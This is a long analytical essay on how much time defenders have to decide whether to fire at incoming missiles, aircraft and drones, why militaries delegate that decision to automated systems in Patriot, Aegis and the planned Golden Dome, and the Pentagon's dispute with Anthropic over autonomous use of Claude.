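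### Position, layers and shelters

A defender without aircraft can move a radar closer to the threat instead of raising it. A ship 50 kilometers closer to the threat gives the ship behind it about four minutes to respond to a subsonic missile. Before the Hawaii tests, Aegis ships had already shown that they could engage a target using only another ship's radar data. But the forward ship gains no time to defend itself, and the ship behind benefits only if it acts on what the forward ship detects, which HMS Sheffield's crew failed to do in 1982.

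In narrow waters, even an airborne radar may not help, because the missile's flight has no earlier part to detect. The Strait of Hormuz is 21 nautical miles wide at its narrowest (Viscovich, 2026, *The Iran War Highlights New Realities and Changing Paradigms*), so a ship in the middle is about 19 kilometers from the nearest point on either shore. With the earlier assumptions, a subsonic missile fired from shore leaves about 34 seconds to decide and a supersonic one leaves none, and the ship can get more time only by operating farther from shore.

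Merchant ships that avoid the Red Sea by sailing around Africa travel about 4,000 extra miles and take 10 to 14 days longer, according to *The Price of Doubt* (Jackson, 2026). A warship may have no alternative route, since its job may be to escort those merchant ships or attack targets ashore. The National Research Council traced much of the Navy's need for missile defense to its mission of operating close to coasts. That mission is a political choice, but a captain can't reverse it when a missile is 30 seconds away.

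Layered defense also gains time, by making it less dangerous to pass up the first chance to fire. Suppose a ship's interceptor stops 80 percent of missiles and its close-in gun stops half of those that reach it. Holding the interceptor back while the crew checks a track lowers the chance of stopping a real missile from 90 percent to 50 percent. Without the gun, that chance would fall from 80 percent to zero. CBO's *Options to Counter Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems* finds that layers provide the most comprehensive defense against small drones because no single system gives full protection. The crew benefits only if the inner layer is switched on, and USS Stark's close-in gun was not.

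Shelters and decoys also make a missed threat easier to survive, though they don't lengthen the window. In the earlier calculation, a hit would kill 20 people, and a crew minimizing expected deaths should fire at a possible two-person aircraft once the chance of a threat exceeds 9 percent. If shelters cut those 20 deaths to 2, the threshold rises to 50 percent, so the crew can hold fire when it is much less sure the aircraft is friendly.

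A shelter has to suit the weapon it protects against. *美軍挨轟近照曝光 E-3預警機機尾斷裂、科威特營地營房被掏空* (吳, 2026) describes photographs of Prince Sultan Air Base that show gutted buildings beside intact concrete walls. The walls were meant to stop grenades and mortar rounds and were nearly useless against attack from the air.

### Rules that settle questions in advance

Much of a crew's time goes to finding out whose aircraft a track is. After the 2003 shootdowns, the Defense Science Board recommended safe return corridors, which are agreed routes where crews would expect friendly aircraft. An Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) also urged crews to use procedures alongside electronic identification, which it judged to have "low reliability".

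By the earlier estimates, an operator needs 7 to 12 seconds to find independent evidence about a track but only 1 or 2 to read a label. If the display marks the corridor, checking it might take about as long as reading a label, which would save 5 to 11 seconds. Against a supersonic sea-skimmer, the whole decision window can be that short. But a damaged aircraft may stray from its corridor, and an enemy who learns the route can use it. A corridor also protects an aircraft only if the crew checks it, and Iran Air 655 was inside its normal air corridor when USS Vincennes shot it down.

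Rules can also require crews to start checking aircraft earlier. In 1987, USS Coontz challenged an approaching military jet at roughly 40 miles. A standing order to challenge every such jet at that distance would have made USS Stark's crew start checking minutes earlier, without committing anyone to fire.

Aegis allows different rules for different threats, which lets the crew save its attention for the tracks that need it. Commanders can also change the rules when they learn of a problem. Forces News notes that if a returning jet's IFF fails, its crew can radio the carrier, which can then order its escorts to tighten their weapons control status. That order would take effect before the jet appeared as a suspicious track, but only if somebody knew about the fault.

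### The attacker's part

The defender can't change the threat's speed and altitude, but the missile's designers made it fast and low partly to leave less time for a response. A subsonic missile flying at 100 meters would give the crew in the sea-skimmer example almost three minutes to decide. Descending to 5 meters cuts that to 64 seconds, and then tripling the speed cuts it to 9 seconds. A chart in Constantine (2001), a history of the Navy's Standard Missile, labels half a century of change in the threats to ships "faster, higher, lower, smaller".

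An attacker can undo the defender's gains. The 27 seconds that a taller mast gains against the subsonic missile disappear if the attacker buys a supersonic one. The attacker can also launch from closer, fire more missiles at once or destroy the radar first, as Iran did. Stephen N R (2026) reports in *Dangerous gamble* that Iran's improving missiles were landing closer to American warships near Hormuz. Any estimate of how much of the window is chosen therefore holds only until the attacker adapts.

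### Two views of a "physical" limit

For some weapons, physics sets the time limit. ARI would exempt systems that destroy incoming munitions from its proposed five-second minimum because their window is "a function of physics, not doctrine". Its clearest example is active protection, in which a tank shoots down an incoming rocket or anti-tank missile. A rocket-propelled grenade fired from 200 meters away at 200 meters per second arrives in one second, and neither a radar mast nor training could give a person enough time to judge the shot.

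Rumbaugh and Karako make the opposing case about radars, arguing that the United States has a "terrestrial bias", a preference for large surface radars inherited from Cold War systems for warning of Soviet bombers and intercontinental missiles. On this view, a crew has only one minute against a cruise missile because of a decision that planners made decades earlier for a different threat. General Atomics, a military drone maker that stands to gain from a move to airborne sensors, helped pay for their study, but the funding does not change the geometry their argument relies on.

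The number of batteries deployed was also a choice. MIT Technology Review interprets the Defense Science Board's findings on 2003 as suggesting that the coalition sent too many Patriot batteries because it overestimated Iraq's forces. The board's public summary is more cautious, but it notes that about 60 batteries and 41,000 flights created millions of chances to misidentify a friendly aircraft. Deploying fewer batteries would have reduced how often someone needed to use a veto, though it would not have given any crew more time to decide.

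The argument that the time limit is chosen can go too far, since almost any accident looks avoidable if the defender could have bought unlimited equipment. A country that declines to spend $75 billion on watching its whole coast has not chosen to give each crew ten seconds. A fairer test is whether the defender could have gained the extra time at a price it already pays elsewhere. That is usually true of a carrier group with its own radar planes, but it may not be true of a lone frigate or a small base.

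ARI's exemption is also too broad by ARI's own reasoning. It covers active protection and "other inbound intercepts", which would include intercepting both a mortar round and a subsonic cruise missile. The table compares the decision times estimated earlier with the times available to a defender that tracks each threat from the assumed starting distance. A large gap means better sensors could provide much of the missing time.

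| Threat and assumed starting distance | Time to decide, as estimated earlier | Time if tracked from the start | What mostly sets the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket or mortar round, 5 km | 7–8 s | 7–8 s | The short flight |
| Anti-radiation missile, 40 km | 6–35 s | 35 s | The attacker's release distance, then the radar's sensitivity |
| Supersonic sea-skimmer, 120 km | 9 s | 2 min | Missile speed and radar height |
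| Subsonic sea-skimmer, 120 km | 64 s | 6.5 min | Radar height |
| Short-range ballistic missile, 300 km | 25 s | 3.5 min | Radar power and outside warning |
| Low-flying aircraft, 400 km | None before it releases a weapon | 18 min | Radar height |
| Slow drone, 300 km | 2.5–19 min | Over 1.5 hours | Detection of a faint echo |

The figure for the ballistic missile starts when its engine burns out. An intercontinental missile's flight time is fixed at about half an hour, but the location of the interceptors determines how much of that time the crew has to decide. If the interceptors needed 5 minutes to reach the warhead instead of 10, the crew would have about 15 minutes instead of 10.

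Better detection adds no time against rockets and mortar rounds, and a base already within their range can become safer only by using shelters or automatic guns, or by moving. Against anti-radiation missiles, better detection can add up to half a minute, but the attacker decides where to release them. The time limit for subsonic cruise missiles, low-flying aircraft and drones depends mostly on where the defender puts its sensors and what it will pay to keep them there. Supersonic sea-skimming missiles fall in between. A radar plane can extend the time from nine seconds to two minutes in open water, but not in a strait 21 nautical miles wide.

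## Is time pressure the reason militaries delegate the decision to fire?

Militaries usually justify automatic firing by saying there is too little time for a person to decide. A captain may prefer that a person judge every shot, but if a missile will arrive before anyone can do so, the captain must let the system fire or risk losing the ship. On this view, an attacker who builds a faster missile forces that choice on the defender.

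Scharre and Horowitz (2015) argue in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* that some attacks come so fast that it would be "physically impossible" for a person to approve each shot and still defend effectively. They counted at least 30 countries that had or were developing defenses with a human-supervised automatic mode. Hawley, a critic of how the Army used Patriot's automatic mode, agrees about one case. If many ballistic missiles arrive together, operators who approve every shot, or who supervise too closely, may be unable to keep up.

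People who cite time pressure may mean that it is necessary for delegation, so militaries delegate only when time is short, or that it is sufficient, so they always delegate when time is short. Time pressure may instead be a justification that militaries offer afterwards for a choice they made on other grounds.

### Speed, numbers and crew size

Official explanations often cite both speed and the number of targets. Breaking Defense (2024) says the automatic modes of Patriot and Aegis are for threats "too fast or numerous" for people to handle in time. Similarly, Horowitz says that a person normally controls the Phalanx gun directly but switches it to automatic mode when there are more threats than a person can track, because the gun can then engage them faster than a person could.

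Speed and numbers create different problems. Let W be the decision window, t the time one operator needs to check one track, n the number of tracks and k the number of operators. If the operators work in parallel, they can check every track only when:

t ≤ W and nt ≤ kW

By the earlier estimate, a proper check takes 11 to 19 seconds, and the midpoint gives t = 15 seconds. A supersonic sea-skimmer leaves about 9 seconds, which fails the first condition no matter how many operators there are. Forty slow drones that the radar detects 10 kilometers away leave about 150 seconds, enough for one operator to check only ten of them but for four operators to check them all.

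Speed therefore rules out a proper check of the supersonic missile, while a military could meet the drones by putting more people at the consoles. If it automates instead, the cost of crews is part of the reason. Scharre and Horowitz list lower personnel costs among the general advantages of autonomy. (The formula ignores the time operators spend coordinating with one another, so it somewhat flatters large crews.)

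An operator can also approve a whole group of targets at once. The Pentagon still counts a weapon as semi-autonomous if an operator selects a "specific target group", such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) points out that the limits of such a group are unclear. Forty drones approaching together from enemy territory might need only a single judgment, but a friendly aircraft among them would then get no separate check.

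Fatigue is another possible reason to automate. After the 2003 shootdowns, the Army's air defense commander, Major General Michael Vane, asked how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Software doesn't get bored, but automation contributes to the crews' boredom by leaving them little to do except watch. Hawley writes that such operators are slower to notice trouble and to take over. Their slowness can then look like a reason to automate more.

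### Patriot and Aegis

Kahn and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) provide the best available comparison of services under similar pressure. They found that Patriot and Aegis offer nearly the same options. Both can identify tracks automatically, propose targets for a person to engage, or fire unless a person intervenes. The Army and the Navy used them very differently.

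| | Army's Patriot | Navy's Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Time to decide, as estimated earlier | About 25 s for a short-range ballistic missile | About 9–64 s for a sea-skimmer |
| Official attitude | 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default | Training and doctrine favored decisions by people |
| Who identifies a track | Software, or a small crew | Several qualified sailors, who can do it by hand even in an automatic mode |
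| Training | Investigators criticized "rote drills" | A 1991 manual warned that IFF equipment might be faulty |

Time pressure can explain why both the Army's and the Navy's systems have an automatic mode, but not why only the Army made it the default. The Navy had captains turn on automatic firing for a particular danger. If time pressure alone determined how much a service delegates, the Navy should have delegated at least as much as the Army when it expected supersonic missiles.

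The comparison isn't a controlled experiment. Kahn and colleagues excluded time constraints from their study, so they did not match the two systems by the seconds available. A cruiser also has a larger watch team than a Patriot battery, which makes it easier to keep people involved. Ships spend months among airliners and their own carrier's jets, while the Army designed Patriot's operation around heavy missile attacks. The Navy's manual appeared three years after USS Vincennes shot down an airliner, so some of its caution may have been a response to that disaster.

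In the Navy, time pressure lowered the standard of evidence for firing but left the decision with a person. The 1991 manual advised crews to get as many aircraft as possible to examine a contact that did not answer an IFF query. But if time was short and no correct reply came, they had to assume that the contact was an enemy. Leaving the decision with a person isn't necessarily safer, since the Vincennes crew also made its own decision.

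After Patriot's second fratricide in 2003, the Air Force also took away the batteries' authority to fire on their own, even though ballistic missiles left no more time to decide than before. The decision shows that a military can respond to mistakes by delegating less, even if that weakens its defense somewhat.

### From ballistic missiles to aircraft

Patriot inherited its automatic mode from Safeguard, and the Army at first told crews not to use it. Patriot had this mode before it could stop ballistic missiles, since the upgrades that let it engage short-range ones began only in 1988. The short flight of a Scud therefore explains why crews turned the mode on in 1991, but not why Patriot already had it.

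After the Gulf War, the Army continued to rely on automatic operation. Hawley argued for caution in 1992, by his account without success, and by 2002 the Army's guidance had made automatic engagement the default. Kahn and colleagues explain this by quoting a passage about ballistic missiles, which leave operators very little time. By contrast, the earlier estimates give operators about 15 minutes to decide on a high-flying aircraft, though they may have no time to decide before a low-flying one releases a weapon.

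It is unclear how often crews set Patriot to fire automatically at aircraft. No one had decided that aircraft required automatic firing when an F/A-18 was shot down in 2003. The jet fell under the automatic setting for ballistic missiles because the system either generated a false missile track or mislabeled the jet as a missile.

Operators trusted the system even when it was not set to fire automatically. Kahn and colleagues report that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode, and a person approved firing on a misidentified track. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide, but their training created more urgency than the time limit did.

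Hawley traces this trust to the Army's self-congratulation after the Gulf War. Critics dispute how many Scuds Patriot stopped, and he declines to settle the question, but a reputation for success could create trust whether or not Patriot had earned it. Anecdotal reports of near-fratricides in 1991 apparently did little to reduce that trust. INSS's *Losing the Loop*, a model of how human involvement declines as autonomy grows, similarly lists perceived reliability as a reason people defer to a system. The model doesn't measure the effect, but it fits what happened with Patriot.

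The Army also reduced its crews' experience and training after the war. Less skilled operators take longer to check a track, so delegation accompanied by such cuts can make the time available seem shorter. If the checking time t rose from 15 seconds to 70, an operator could no longer check even a subsonic sea-skimmer within its 64-second window, although the missile would be no faster. A commander might then correctly say there was no time for a human check, but personnel policy would be part of the reason.

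Hawley's account of how the Pentagon buys weapons helps explain why an unsuitable mode can last. Program offices fix detailed requirements early and leave most of the serious evaluation until a system is nearly complete. When crews discover a problem, there is seldom enough time or money left to redesign the system.

The American military was adding automation as it became possible long before Patriot. CNAS (2021) describes SAGE, an early American computer network for air defense. At first, operators ordered the weapons to engage, but later the network could send updates directly to the weapons. The military kept adding autonomy to its weapons as technology improved. Growing threats could explain this history as well as growing capability could.

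There is less evidence that manufacturers drove the change. Just Security warns that contractors will describe their products in whatever terms win contracts, but one of its examples suggests that marketing did not lead to delegation. Anduril, an American weapons company, marketed its Altius drone as able to complete a mission under human supervision. Its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still had to approve each attack, so the drone's technical abilities did not determine how much its users delegated.

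### Does human review lose engagements?

In December 2023 Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, made the argument from speed bluntly: "If the human is in the loop, you will lose." The U.S. Air Force's *DAF leaders emphasize adapting AI for warfighting success* reports that he accepted human supervision of an AI system but said that trying to intervene would also mean losing. He was speaking about AI in battle generally, not about missile defense. Defense One's *Humans must be accountable for AI in war, Air Force secretary says* (2023) reports that at the same forum he insisted people would remain responsible, because laws apply to them and not to machines.

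A May 2026 opinion article in The Cipher Brief argues that human review can be "the step that ensures we lose" in cyber defense, where attackers may exploit a software flaw before a person has approved the fix. The article calls lethal force a harder case and rejects full autonomy for systems that have not earned enough trust.

Kendall's claim holds for some missile threats but not others. A 15-second check fits easily within the window for a single subsonic sea-skimmer, but not for a supersonic one. A quick approval that only confirms the software's label takes about 3 seconds, which would use a third of the time available against the supersonic missile and add almost no independent judgment. The Cipher Brief article calls this kind of review the worst of both options because it slows the defense without making it safer. The article recommends either slowing or narrowing the system until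 a person can check its output, or admitting that the decision is automatic and designing the controls accordingly.

ARI agrees that short windows and automation bias can turn supervision into rubber-stamping, but warns that enemies can exploit a defender's reliance on automation with deceptive inputs and electronic warfare. Responding faster doesn't help if the enemy has tricked the system into choosing the wrong target.

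Critics at a Washington hearing in September 2026 warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can check it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). They were discussing strikes, where the attacker can often choose when to act. A missile defense crew usually can't, so speed is a stronger argument for delegating the decision to fire in defense than in attack.

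Some advocates of automation worry more about competition than about any single missile. Scharre (2018) uses the term "Terminator Dilemma" for the choice a country faces if enemies with fewer concerns about autonomous weapons gain an advantage by using them. But a defender has the same number of seconds to respond to an incoming missile whether a person or a computer launched it. Automation changes the defender's problem mainly by letting the enemy send more weapons or coordinate them better. *Swords and Shields* reports that the threat of drone swarms, which is also a problem of numbers, is already driving improvements in air defense.

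By July 2026, Kendall was also arguing for delegation on grounds of accuracy. He said that once AI was better than a person at deciding whom to kill, and people were confident of that, they should "let the AI do it" (Air Force Times' *‘Let the AI do it’*). If he is right, a military should delegate to such software even when a person has an hour to decide. Speed can justify delegating to software that is less accurate than a person only when there isn't time for a proper check.

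### What time pressure explains

Time pressure is not enough to make militaries delegate the decision to fire. The Navy kept automatic firing as an exception, the Air Force withdrew the batteries' authority, and Britain's Rapier missile still needed an operator to fire it despite a response time of about six seconds. Defenders who refuse to delegate will probably lose when the window is too short for a person even to approve the shot, or when a crew insists on a full check of a supersonic sea-skimmer. The claim that they will lose is much less convincing for a lone subsonic missile or a high-flying aircraft.

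Militaries sometimes delegate the decision to fire even when they aren't under time pressure. Israel's Harpy drone, which dates from the early 1990s, searches for enemy radars and attacks them without further approval, although its users aren't facing a missile seconds away. The Arms Control Association's *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’* identifies another reason for such autonomy, which is that an enemy can't jam a communications link if the weapon doesn't need one. This reason applies less to most missile defenses, because their operators sit close to the weapon.

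American policy also now makes exceptions for autonomous weapons outside emergencies. The Pentagon's directive requires senior officials to review many autonomous weapons but exempts some defensive ones. In 2012, the exemption for defenses that use lethal force covered only those protecting crewed bases and vehicles from "time-critical or saturation attacks". The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) added supervised weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles and vessels, without requiring that the attack be fast or large. If nobody is aboard the vessel, the earlier calculation of expected deaths gives little reason to risk firing at a crewed aircraft.

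The exemption removes an extra review but does not authorize anyone to fire. Horowitz, whose office rewrote the directive, says the ordinary reviews are enough for types of defensive systems that have existed for decades. His reason is experience with such systems, not a shortage of time. In 2026 the White House ordered the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days.

For Patriot, time pressure was partly a justification offered afterwards. It gave the Army a good reason to use automatic mode against Scuds, but the Army then relied on automation more widely than that reason supported. Hawley's account suggests the Army misplaced its trust in automation more than it acted dishonestly. A service that delegated only because of time pressure would turn automatic firing on for the threats that required it and off once they had passed, roughly as the Navy's Aegis training center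 taught its captains to do.

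## Could anyone veto a shot by Golden Dome?

On January 27, 2025, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to design a missile shield for the whole United States. Officials first called it "Iron Dome for America" and soon renamed it Golden Dome. The order requires space-based interceptors "capable of boost-phase intercept" (quoted in Stein, Lewis and Lair, 2026, *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*). These interceptors would wait in low orbit and hit a missile during its boost phase, while its engines are still burning.

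Intercepting a missile in the boost phase is attractive because it has not yet released any decoys. After the engines stop, light decoys travel through space on the same path as the warhead, and defenders have trouble telling them apart. But the boost phase lasts only a few minutes, and most of that time goes to detecting the missile and reaching it. Stein and colleagues consider space-based interceptors a poor choice because they would be expensive and easy for Russia or China to get around.

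### The price of 30 seconds

The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) works out the timeline for two North Korean intercontinental missiles. Solid-fuel missiles burn out much sooner than liquid-fuel ones.

| | Hwasong-15 (liquid fuel) | Hwasong-18 (solid fuel) |
|---|---|---|
| Engines burn out | 289 s after launch | About 170 s |
| Sensors detect the launch | 45 s | 30 s |
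| Earliest possible shot | 65 s | 45 s |
| Latest useful hit | 285 s | 165 s |
| Left for the decision and the interceptor's flight | 220 s | 120 s |
| Interceptors needed if they fire at once | 400 | 1,600 |
| Interceptors needed with 30 s to decide | 500 | 3,600 |

The last two rows are minimums for stopping a single missile, and they leave Alaska and the northernmost American cities undefended. The numbers are large because satellites keep moving and only a few are near any launch site at a given moment.

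A simplified example shows how seconds turn into satellites. Suppose a missile burns for 180 seconds, the defense needs 40 seconds to detect and track it, and the interceptor flies for 120 seconds. That leaves 20 seconds to decide. At 5 kilometers per second, the interceptor can reach a missile 600 kilometers away. If the operator takes ten seconds longer, it can reach only 550 kilometers. Each interceptor guards a circle, so the number needed for the same coverage grows by a factor of:

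(600/550)² ≈ 1.19

If the decision takes t seconds, an interceptor can reach 5 × (140 − t) kilometers. Taking ten more seconds to decide therefore requires about 19 percent more interceptors. Taking a full minute would require about three times as many as firing immediately.

The physicists' numbers for the solid-fuel missile rise even faster, partly because their interceptor needs about 40 seconds to reach its top speed. A delay shortens the time it flies at that speed.

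A designer can also keep the number of satellites fixed and make each one faster, which takes more fuel. Wright (2026), in *Space-based Missile Defense*, calculated the effect on weight for 2,000 evenly spaced satellites facing a missile that burns for three minutes. Each satellite would weigh 855 kilograms if it fired as soon as it could, and 2,490 kilograms if it waited 30 seconds.

That adds 3,270 tonnes to the constellation. The American Physical Society puts the cost of building and launching commercial Starlink satellites at about $3 million per tonne, and gives an older estimate of $32 million to $54 million per tonne for military interceptors. The 30 seconds would therefore cost about $10 billion at the Starlink rate, or between $105 billion and $177 billion at the military rate, and the government would pay again whenever the satellites wore out. The physicists know of no Pentagon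 program that has achieved commercial savings on a whole system. For comparison, General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, puts the program's cost at $185 billion over ten years.

### What the extra seconds are for

The human operator accounts for only part of this decision time. The physicists define it as the time needed to establish whether the object is an intercontinental missile, another kind of rocket or a deception, to resolve doubts about the defense's own condition, and to improve the track. A computer also needs time for most of these tasks. Lamb (2026), in *The "Golden Dome"*, estimates that even an automatic system would usually need 30 seconds or more after it could first fire to determine whether the rocket was a missile on an attack course.

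An operator could follow the track while the software gathered this evidence. By the earlier estimates, an operator needs about 3 seconds to notice an alert, read a label and act. In the simplified example, adding 3 seconds to a 30-second wait reduces the reach from 550 kilometers to 535, which requires about 6 percent more interceptors. Most of the expense of delay comes from waiting to learn what the rocket is, whoever makes the decision.

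The operator would still see little at first. In Wright's account, the missile travels less than 10 kilometers in the 15 seconds before the first possible shot. After another 30 seconds, it has traveled about 70 kilometers, and a solid-fuel missile has dropped its first stage, which confirms its type. By the earlier estimate, a person could do a proper check in 11 to 19 seconds, but much of the useful evidence would arrive near the end of those 30 seconds.

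Priedhorsky and Wells (2026), in *Space-Based Missile Defense with Early Interceptor Launch Strategies*, propose that interceptors leave orbit as soon as the system identifies a threat and correct their course as the track improves. This would need motors that can vary their thrust and reliable early detection, which they leave for later work. Wright doubts the value of firing so early, because an interceptor launched on a rough track needs more fuel for corrections.

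If early launch worked, an abort could replace the veto. In the simplified example, an interceptor that left at once would fly for up to 140 seconds, and an operator could spend most of that time deciding whether to call it off. Aborting would require a communications link that still worked and an interceptor that responded to the command. Each abort would also use up one of the few interceptors within reach, so an enemy could launch cheap decoy rockets to open a gap in the defense.

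An enemy could also shorten the boost phase. Wright cites Defense Department studies which found that long-range missiles could burn out in less than a minute. Removing the operator would not help against such missiles, because the defense cannot fire until about 45 seconds after launch, which would leave the interceptor almost no time to reach them before they burn out.

### The case for full autonomy

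Lisa Porter, a former deputy under secretary of defense for research and engineering, made the most sweeping argument against human control at an online event in August 2025. "There's not going to be a man" in the loop, on it or anywhere near it, she said, according to the transcript in the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's *Virtual CRT Space Based Interceptors* (2025).

Porter argued that a Russian or Chinese attack would involve many missiles and many interceptors at once, while the enemy jammed communications and fed the sensors false data. She said no command center would have a complete picture, so parts of the system would have to make decisions on their own. She mocked plans that assume one or two missiles and 20 minutes for each, which would leave plenty of time for human control. She wanted early experiments to run without human control, even when the numbers were small enough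 for people to handle.

Her most specific figure is for a surface-launched interceptor chasing a hypersonic missile, one that maneuvers at more than five times the speed of sound. The interceptor gets its last update from the ground less than about seven seconds before its own sensor has to find the target. Such a short interval is a good reason to automate the final approach, but a person could have approved the launch well before then.

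Her argument about numbers is stronger. If 300 missiles were launched at once and each proper check took 15 seconds, checking them all within 20 seconds would take 300 operators. But matching interceptors to missiles is separate from deciding whether to start shooting. A computer could do the matching after a person made one decision about the whole attack, much as Safeguard's computer ran most of the battle after a person gave the go-ahead. It is also much harder to mistake 300 simultaneous launches for something harmless than to mistake a single launch.

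If jamming cuts an interceptor off from its operators, the interceptor must either hold fire or fire without them, and designers have to choose which in advance. The Pentagon has not published that choice for Golden Dome.

Michael Griffin, a former under secretary of defense who spoke at the same event, agreed with Porter about autonomy but called attacking intercontinental missiles in their boost phase "a fool's errand". He estimated that a fleet of reasonable size would have less than a 1 percent chance of getting a shot at a given missile. He preferred to intercept later, during the midcourse phase, when the warhead coasts through space and the defense has 10 or 20 minutes.

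The Pentagon is considering both boost-phase and midcourse interceptors. In November 2025 the Space Force paid for boost-phase prototypes, and in December it asked companies for midcourse ones, according to Breaking Defense's *To overcome Golden Dome affordability hurdle, DoD needs acquisition reform, AI* (2026). Defense One (2026) gives interceptors in space perhaps 15 minutes to reach a target in midcourse, compared with less than three in the boost phase. A person could easily veto a single shot in 15 minutes. But midcourse interceptors would again face decoys, and it isn't clear that an operator could tell them from warheads any better than the software could.

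### The 90-second scenario

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, used Golden Dome as an example in a dispute with Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude. Anthropic's terms barred using Claude in fully autonomous weapons. Michael wanted the military to be free to use it for any lawful purpose.

In Michael's scenario, a Chinese hypersonic missile is approaching and the United States has 90 seconds to respond. He said a human operator "may not be able to discriminate with their own eyes" what to hit. He also said an autonomous response would carry little risk because it would happen in space and "you're just trying to hit something that's trying to get you" (SecurityWeek, *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*).

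The two sides disagree about how Anthropic answered. Pirate Wires (2026) published Michael's account, in which the company said the scenario might qualify for an exception but asked him to call each time he needed one. He said 20 people in the room could confirm this. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic*, an unnamed defense official describes a similar exchange about an intercontinental missile. The official said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in effect that the Pentagon could call and they would work it out.

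Anthropic called that account "patently false" and said it had agreed to let the military use Claude for missile defense. It said it objected to fully autonomous weapons because today's AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" to power them. Michael said the company had offered exceptions for the hypersonic missile and for a drone swarm. He rejected them because he could not predict every use the military might need over the next 20 years.

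On both accounts, Anthropic was willing to allow at least some missile defense. Anthropic and the Pentagon still disagreed over who would decide about uses that nobody had listed yet. By early March 2026 the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, which cut off its defense work, and Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude. Anthropic said it would sue.

The scenario is weaker as an argument about human control. If the interceptor needs 60 of the 90 seconds to reach its target, the operator has 30 seconds left for a proper check, but if it needs 80, the operator has 10 and can do little more than accept the software's label. Michael also told Pirate Wires that it would be impractical to station people in space to take the shot, but they could do it from the ground, since a radio signal relayed through a satellite 36,000 kilometers up arrives in about a quarter of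 a second.

It is also doubtful that an interceptor in orbit could hit the missile Michael described. Griffin thought it probably couldn't if the missile was a hypersonic weapon gliding through the atmosphere, because the interceptor would have to survive reentry and couldn't see for part of the way down. He recommended firing interceptors from land or sea instead.

### Mistaking a space launch for an attack

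Michael has a point about the risk, since no airliner flies at the altitude where these interceptors would work. But the system still has to establish that a target is "something that's trying to get you" before it fires. In 2003, Patriot crews shot down friendly aircraft that they believed were missiles.

Rockets that carry satellites can closely resemble missiles. Wright notes that Russia's Start-1 satellite launcher uses the stages of the Topol ballistic missile. The American Physical Society thinks the rocket Iran used to put a satellite into orbit in 2020 could probably be turned into a long-range missile. In the first minute, an announced launch time and a known launch site may be better evidence of whether a rocket is a weapon than any tracking data.

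A mistaken shot at an uncrewed rocket might kill nobody directly, but it could start a war. The physicists point out that missiles from many North Korean sites would still be over China when intercepted, so the defense would be firing over another nuclear power. Even a hit on an attacking missile may leave the warhead intact, to fall short and explode in China, Russia or Canada.

The earlier threshold for firing, F/(F + M), can account for this danger. The physicists estimate that one warhead over a large city could kill a million people, so M is a million. Suppose a mistaken shot has a 1 percent chance of starting a war that kills 10 million. F is then 100,000 expected deaths, and the system should fire only if the chance of a real attack exceeds about 9 percent.

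Suppose also that countries launch 300 harmless rockets a year and the software mislabels one in 1,000 as an attack, or 0.3 false alarms a year. If the chance of a real attack in a quiet year is one in 1,000, an attack label is correct only about once in 300 times, far below the threshold. If a crisis raises the chance of an attack within the next week to 10 percent, a label that week is correct about 95 percent of the time. These inputs are invented, but they show why the same software might need a person's approval in one month and not in another.

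### Who moves the slider?

*Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire* (Gopalaswamy and Dant, 2026) reports that Guetlein described such an arrangement in September 2026. He said control can be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime and that the military can automate more of it as threats speed up.

Gopalaswamy and Dant support Golden Dome and accept that a large attack would leave no time for a human to decide on each shot. They object that Guetlein described a slider without specifying who moves it. Someone has to decide whether the threat has accelerated, which shots the system may then take alone, and what it should do with a track that could be a launch or debris. An enemy might also learn what moves the slider.

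The calculation above depends on the estimated chance of an attack, so whoever makes that estimate largely decides whether the system may fire on a label. That person could have hours or days to think, unlike an operator watching a rocket climb. On an Aegis ship, the captain makes the estimate. For Golden Dome, this was still undecided in August 2025, when Riki Ellison, head of the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance, said the commands were still working out who would control the interceptors in space. He expected it to be the head of U.S. Northern Command.

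A surprise attack is the hardest case for the slider. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reports that Guetlein's priorities include defending against a "decapitation" attack, a sudden strike on the country's leaders. Such an attack would probably come while the system was still on its peacetime setting, and it might kill the people with authority to change that setting.

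Covering one solid-fuel missile requires 1,600 interceptors if the system fires at once, but 3,600 if an operator takes 30 seconds to decide. If the United States put up only 1,600 and waited for an operator, its coverage would have gaps, and an enemy could track the satellites and launch through one. The Pentagon can therefore keep Guetlein's promise of full human control in peacetime and maintain continuous boost-phase coverage only if it buys the larger constellation in advance.

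Gopalaswamy and Dant want rules written and rehearsed in advance, and offer Israel's Home Front Command as a model. Its radars can trigger a public warning within seconds, with no person involved. The comparison supports preparing rules in advance, but a mistaken interception could destroy another country's rocket, whereas a false siren sends people to shelters for a few minutes.

### What the Pentagon has tested

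The first large tests of Golden Dome, in 2026, focused on command software and the links between sensors and weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026). One took place in June at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. Officials have released few details and have not said whether an operator tried to stop a shot, or whether the sensors had to distinguish a satellite launch from an attack.

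Gopalaswamy and Dant complain that the government has bought sensors and is buying interceptors but has not bought "the decision", meaning the rules that connect them. The tests partly address this complaint, since any rule needs working links. But a test can prove that a firing order reaches an interceptor without establishing who may give or cancel the order.

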